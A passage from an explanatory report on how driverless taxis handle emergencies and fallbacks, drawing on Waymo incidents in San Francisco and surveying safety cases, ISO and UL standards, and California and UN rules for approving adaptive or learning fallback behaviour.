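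The communication delay is short compared with the wait for a person to answer. Waymo (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A taxi travelling at 18 metres per second covers 4.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, or nine metres during a 500-millisecond round trip. The person also needs time, probably several seconds, to understand the scene. In the queue example, the wait for an answer is 900 times as long as that round trip.

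Remote staff can therefore do little in the first moments of an emergency, when the car has to respond on its own. They can help afterwards, as they might have after the Cruise collision if the taxi had stayed still.

The event that makes cars need advice may also cut their link to the remote staff who give it. Waymo's description of a backlog suggests that many cars could still reach its staff during the December blackout, but a longer power cut or an earthquake might disable mobile networks. Spacecraft and drones have fixed rules for losing contact with their operators. Robotaxis need such rules too, and the rules should also cover requests that nobody answers.

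Suppose each car in the queue example waits at most 30 seconds for an answer, then proceeds as it would at an ordinary four-way stop. At 8 per cent, about 31 cars would be waiting at any moment instead of 300. About 21 cars a minute would cross without confirmation, so this is safe only if the car's own judgement is good enough. If it is not, the car could instead pull over after 30 seconds, provided it can reach the kerb. Either rule works for a fleet of any size, because each car runs it on its own computer.

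### Flat batteries on the Fourth of July

Cars can also get stuck at the same time because they are in the same traffic. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after fireworks at San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge. Several ran out of battery, and crews had to tow them. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that cars stopped in the middle of the road and took several hours to clear.

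A battery rule that is sensible for one car can fail in this situation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a car leaves for its charger when it has 6 kilowatt-hours left. If its computers, sensors and air conditioning use 2 kilowatts, it can stand still for three hours, which is ample for an ordinary delay. In a four-hour jam, every car that started near the limit runs out. Each stranded car then holds up the traffic behind it, so cars that started with more charge may run out as well.

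A car stuck in a jam may be unable to reach the roadside because other vehicles surround it, even if it has kept enough power in reserve for a controlled stop. It would have to leave the traffic before its battery was low, or the company would have to keep it away from the area. A car can measure its own charge, but predicting that the road to the charger will be blocked for hours may require information about the whole city. After the July stranding, San Francisco's mayor contacted the state about what it could do, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026).

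### Pausing the whole fleet

On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped at about 10:20 am in front of water coming out of manhole covers, blocking one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. A passenger elsewhere in the city reported that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach support. He guessed that too many people were calling, but this can't be confirmed from his account alone.

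Stopping before the water was safer for the car than driving into it, as another Waymo had done in April, but it delayed the drivers behind. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several robotaxis caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets.

Waymo then suspended its Bay Area service for the rest of the day. The pause began at about 11 am, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in The Machine Record, a register of incidents based on press reports. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand.

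The pause was a fallback that people chose for the whole fleet. Flooding across the region triggered it, which no single car could observe. The company stopped offering rides and would resume when it judged that conditions had improved. A fleet-wide fallback can work even if individual cars are poor at recognising the hazard. California's freeway restriction on Waymo, imposed earlier that month, also applied to all of the company's driverless cars in the state, but a regulator chose it.

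Cars still have to leave the streets after a company suspends service, so if it waits until they are stuck, it has to bring them back through the same floodwater and traffic. The following week, Waymo acted earlier. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company announced on a Sunday that it would pause service at 4 am on Monday 23 November, ahead of forecast storms and very high tides.

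An early pause may be unnecessary. If an unnecessary pause causes 1 unit of harm, and leaving the fleet on the road in a serious flood causes 10 units more than pausing, then pausing is better when the chance of such a flood exceeds about 9 per cent. In November, officials had already asked people to avoid nonessential travel, which reduced the harm of a pause. The calculation would change if many residents relied on robotaxis to evacuate or reach a hospital. Smith includes such dependence among the problems that emergency plans should cover.

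### What the crash record leaves out

At the city's hearing on the blackout, Waymo said that its cars had 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers over the same distance. The accuracy of the company's comparison depends on whether the human drivers covered similar roads and on how completely each group's crashes were recorded. But a reduction anywhere near that size would be a large benefit.

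*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that considered Waymo's crash figures alongside disruption to emergency crews and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. A fleet can have few crashes and still cause these other problems. The Waymo car that delayed the ambulance did not have to hit anything to cause harm, since a patient can get worse while waiting, and collision figures do not include that harm.

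Crash rates per mile also barely reflect rare events that affect a whole city. A stationary car covers no distance, so an evening of blocked junctions hardly changes the average. The crash rate could keep falling even as the fleet grew large enough to overwhelm its remote staff in the next blackout.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fleet prevents nine serious crashes a year but delays ten ambulances during a blackout, and that each delay adds a 2 per cent chance of a death or serious injury. The expected number of deaths or serious injuries from the delays is 0.2, far fewer than the crashes prevented. If the fleet delayed 500 ambulances after an earthquake, the expected number would be ten, enough to cancel about a year's benefit. Whether the fleet prevents more harm than it causes could therefore depend on disasters that a few years of ordinary driving would not include.

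The city would need to know how long cars blocked each road and which emergency vehicles they delayed to make this comparison with real figures. SFMTA says it has no access to the detailed reports on the length and location of stops because Waymo has claimed they are confidential. At the March hearing, Waymo also declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic during the blackout.

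## What must a maker show before a fallback enters service?

Regulators have to decide whether to allow a fleet on the road before it has a record of crashes or blocked streets. They increasingly ask the maker for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike a test report, a safety case includes the reasoning that connects the results to that conclusion.

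The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the state's 2026 rules, requires a maker's safety argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". The argument must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury "or exacerbating injury". Exacerbating injury would include a taxi dragging a person it has already hit.

### A safety case for pulling over

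Suppose a maker wants to show that its taxi can pull over safely after losing one short-range lidar. The top claim has to state its limits, such as dry roads with a shoulder and a speed limit of 40 mph or less. The maker then divides it into smaller claims that tests can support:

| Claim | Evidence the maker might offer |
|---|---|
| The taxi detects the lost lidar in time | Detection times from 1,000 deliberate lidar failures |
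| It pulls over only where that is the right response | Tests with blocked shoulders, recent collisions and people close to the car |
| It can tell whether the lane to its right is clear | Recorded traffic with the lidar's data removed, and track tests with motorcycles |
| Its steering, brakes and power last until it stops | Hardware tests and a calculation of reserve power |
| It stops clear of traffic and stays there | Measured stopping positions and tests of the parking brake |

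The maker also has to argue that these claims are enough to support the top claim. A safety case for the Cruise taxi that left out the claim about when to pull over could have had excellent evidence for every other claim and still not supported the top one.

The weakest claim is the one about the neighbouring lane, because the failed lidar is one of the sensors that would normally support it. A mistake here could put the taxi in a motorcyclist's path. Suppose this claim holds in 99 per cent of pull-overs, each of the other four holds in 99.9 per cent, and failures are independent. The manoeuvre then succeeds about 98.6 per cent of the time. Perfecting the other four would raise that only to 99 per cent, while improving the lane claim to 99.9 per cent would raise it to 99.5 per cent.

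To show with 95 per cent confidence that the lane check is correct at least 99.9 per cent of the time, the maker would need about 3,000 varied trials without an error. If it cannot get that evidence, it can narrow the top claim, for instance by letting the taxi pull over only from the lane next to the shoulder and only at low speed.

A safety case can look thorough and still be wrong. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because its writers assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. A reviewer therefore needs to look for evidence against each claim as well as check the evidence the maker supplies.

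### What the standards ask of a fallback

ISO 26262 covers harm caused by faults. For each hazard, the maker rates how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily a driver could prevent it. These ratings determine how strict the development process must be. The maker also specifies a safe state and a deadline for reaching it, called the fault-tolerant time interval. If the car cannot reach the safe state in time, the maker must specify an emergency operation that keeps the car safe until it does. For example, the car could drive to the shoulder without a lidar.

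ISO 21448 covers designs that are inadequate even when nothing is broken. The maker looks for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as spray that resembles snow, and reduces the risk from those it finds. It must also argue that the dangerous conditions it has not found are rare enough. A fallback needs this analysis for both its trigger and its response, because the Waymo car that entered floodwater detected the water and then responded badly.

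UL 4600, which the safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the safety case itself. Shinde and colleagues describe it as non-prescriptive. It lists topics the argument should address, including fallback performance, but sets no pass mark. Under the standard, makers should also track measurements during service that could show a claim is false. If the safety case assumes that 1 per cent of pull-overs end in a live lane and the fleet records 5 per cent, the maker has to revise the argument even if nobody has been hurt.

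Under ASTM F3269, which covers aircraft that use runtime assurance, the maker must show that the monitor, the switch and the backup are reliable enough for the hazard. The maker does not need the same evidence for the complex controller, so a learned controller is much easier to include if there is a trustworthy backup.

None of the four standards sets a limit on how often a pull-over may fail. ISO 26262 has numerical targets for random hardware failures, but those targets don't cover a car that pulls into an occupied lane while its hardware is working correctly.

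### A proposal to grade fallbacks

ISO 26262's rating of how easily a driver could prevent harm makes little sense for a car without a driver. Shinde and colleagues, half of whom work at the driverless-truck company Torc Robotics, propose supplementing it with "transferability". This is the car's ability to switch from normal driving to a dedicated fallback and reach a safe state before the deadline, without creating new hazards. They suggest four classes:

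| Class | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| T0 | The car switches seamlessly and consistently meets the deadline |
| T1 | The fallback is reliable, with minor loss of function |
| T2 | The fallback works only under some conditions, and may offer only an in-lane stop |
| T3 | The car has no usable fallback, or the fallback often fails |

A maker would assign the class from the lower confidence limit on the success rate instead of the observed rate. With no failures, the lower limit at 95 per cent confidence is 97 per cent after 100 pull-overs and 99.7 per cent after 1,000. Each result would apply only to a stated fault and part of the operational design domain.

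The most useful part of the proposal compares the class a design should achieve with the class that tests support in a particular place. Suppose the taxi should achieve T1 because of its spare hardware, but the evidence supports only T2 on one road where parked vans often block the shoulder. The maker would have to qualify its claim, test further or keep the taxi off that road. If the gap were two classes or more, the claim would be invalid there until the maker changed the design or the domain.

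Shinde and colleagues would also use studies with human observers to measure how well people nearby can anticipate the car's movements. A pull-over could then score well for reaching the shoulder but badly for predictability if it surprised the drivers behind.

The proposal has no fixed thresholds, because Shinde and colleagues want them to vary with the vehicle, the domain and the risk people will tolerate. One company could therefore classify as T1 what another classifies as T2. The classes would be more useful for finding gaps in a single company's evidence than for comparing companies, at least until a standards body agreed on the thresholds.

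### California's rules

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), makers of light vehicles must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to deploy driverless vehicles. For heavy vehicles, each distance is 500,000 miles.

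These distances are too short to prove much about rare emergencies. A fleet that drives 50,000 miles without a serious injury could still have a true rate as high as one per 16,700 miles, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The safety case therefore matters a great deal, but the maker has to submit only a "comprehensive description" of it and the evidence. The DMV may ask outside experts to help review this description.

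California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a maker's application to describe how the car reacts outside its design domain. The examples include stopping automatically, moving away from active lanes and continuing to a safer place. A remote driver may also take over, or a remote assistant may ask the car to stop.

The maker must also describe how the car comes to a controlled stop after a dangerous failure, including how it moves a safe distance from active lanes "to the extent practicable". This wording is weaker than the minimum Bryant Walker Smith proposed, because a maker could choose to leave out a backup sensor and then argue that reaching the shoulder was not practicable without it.

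For driverless cars, the applicant must explain what happens if the communication link fails and what each member of staff does once a car has stopped. The description of the safety case must also cover response times for remote assistance. These requirements address weaknesses that the San Francisco blackout exposed, but the rules set no minimum for how many cars staff must be able to help at once.

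Since 1 July 2026, makers of light driverless vehicles have had to certify that staff will answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Officials can also send an emergency geofence, which marks an area that cars must leave or avoid. The company must issue that instruction to its fleet within two minutes, although a car boxed in by traffic may take much longer to leave.

Makers must report immobilised vehicles every quarter. A driverless car counts as immobilised if it stops in an active lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The reports would omit most of Waymo's long stops during the blackout, because those cars eventually drove on by themselves, and could omit a car that blocked an ambulance for ten minutes.

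### The United Nations regulations

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways and similar roads while a driver remains available. It originally applied at speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

The regulation requires the car to begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre" if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. The manoeuvre normally starts no sooner than ten seconds after the request, but it may start at once after a severe failure. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds and another 163 while braking at that limit. A testing agency can check such figures on a track.

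The new UN rules leave the maker much more freedom. They consist of Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation that countries can build into their own systems. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley notes that the draft global regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements and mandates no particular technology.

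*The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules separate systems that need a person ready to take over from those that do not. If that person is absent or fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says the regulation determines when a car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops. The car should be stationary with its parking brake on, whether in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in a parking space. Either a fixed or an adaptive response could therefore qualify.

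The maker still has to explain its choice. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a late amendment to the global regulation covers how makers describe a feature's response to failures, including fallback operation, redundancy and the use of different kinds of system.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted and take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object. The earliest date is therefore the end of January 2027, much later than UN News suggested in June, when it reported a one-month wait.

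The United States belongs to the agreement behind the global regulation, but not to the one behind Regulation 185. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start bringing the global regulation into its own law, and must give written notice if it decides it cannot.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported adopting the global regulation but objected to parts of the draft. American makers certify their own vehicles, so federal safety standards must be objective enough for them to check their own compliance. The alliance argues that there is no agreed way to measure the draft's benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver", and that safety-case duties regulate a company's internal processes instead of the vehicle. It prefers measurable tests based on scenarios.

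This is a reasonable account of American law, but such tests cover only listed scenarios. The benchmark also covers unlisted situations, but it leaves more to the assessor's judgement. The European Union's rules use both methods, supplementing tests with the maker's documentation that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

The draft would require a car to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent", a provision that would have applied directly to the Cruise accident. The alliance objects that such agents may take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. Letting trained remote staff release the car after viewing the scene would meet much of this objection.

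### Why adaptive responses are harder to approve

An adaptive response needs more evidence than a fixed one, whichever regulator reviews it, because more factors can change what the car does. A car that always brakes in a straight line will do so whatever is in the next lane. Its tests might vary speed, grip, slope and the curve of the road, which gives 625 combinations with five levels of each. An adaptive response might also depend on the width of the shoulder, obstacles on it, the gap in the next lane, the speed of the traffic there, the light and the state of the sensors. With five levels of all ten factors, there are almost 9.8 million combinations.

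The maker can test the fallback in a sample of possible emergencies, but the result depends on how well the sample matches real ones. Because real emergencies are rare, the maker may have few to compare the sample with.

If the taxi passes 3,000 trials but keeps learning in service, adjusting its network after every trip, the results apply only to the network as it was before those adjustments. If 1,000 taxis learn separately, the company soon has 1,000 different controllers, none of which has passed the trials. A harmful change to a fallback could also go unnoticed for months, until an emergency triggers the fallback.

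### Freezing the software

A maker can most simply stop the learning before release. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning in aviation covers only models that are frozen when the regulator approves them. The FAA similarly distinguishes "learned" systems from "learning" ones. A frozen network can still respond to new conditions, as the one in the four-legged A1 robot did.

Freezing lets the maker test the same version that it releases, but every car then repeats a newly discovered mistake until the next release. The maker also has to decide how much of the safety case each release affects. A new version of the lane check might require another 3,000 trials, while a change to the passenger display might require none.

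Rules differ on when a maker must go back to the regulator. California requires an amended application before a maker adds a new type of road, a new area or a new vehicle model, or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph. The list does not include software updates, so a maker might be able to replace a straight stop with a learned pull-over without applying again, although the DMV can suspend a permit immediately if vehicles have autonomous functions that the maker did not disclose. UN Regulation 156, by contrast, requires a maker to check whether an update affects an approved system, and to seek further approval if it does.

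### Approving the envelope

A regulator could instead approve the limits on a controller and the mechanism that enforces them, which is the approach behind ASTM F3269. The taxi's learning controller could then change without a new approval, as long as it could not alter the monitor, the backup or the limits.

A monitored envelope works best for limits the machine can measure, such as speed or distance from the ground. "Do not enter a lane where people are working" is much harder to enforce, because the monitor has to recognise such a lane. If it needs a learned perception network to do so, the maker must produce evidence that the network is reliable, which is the kind of evidence the envelope was supposed to make unnecessary. A walking robot's backup must also keep the robot balanced, so it may be nearly as complex as the controller it guards.

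### Approving changes in advance

Another option comes from medical-device regulation, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a maker include a predetermined change control plan when it submits a device for review. In guidance completed in December 2024, the agency asks for a description of each planned change, a protocol for developing and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan may need one.

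A plan for the taxi might allow the company to retrain the network that checks the next lane. The protocol could require 3,000 trials with a failed lidar and forbid the release of any version that missed more motorcycles than the current one. It could also require the company to keep the old version ready in case the new one performed badly on the road. Letting the taxi pull over after a collision would be a different kind of change, so the company would have to apply again.

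The method is easier to use for a device that reads medical scans, because its maker can compare each version with many scans that doctors have labelled. A taxi company has few recordings of real emergencies, and none that show what would have happened if the car had responded differently. The company would have to rely more on simulation, so the regulator would need to approve the simulator as well as the plan.

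Advance approval also works better for changes made between trips than for changes made during an emergency. If a car updates its model of tyre grip while it is skidding, nobody can test the new model before the car uses it. The maker would have to show in advance that every model the learning method could produce stays within safe limits, which again requires an envelope.
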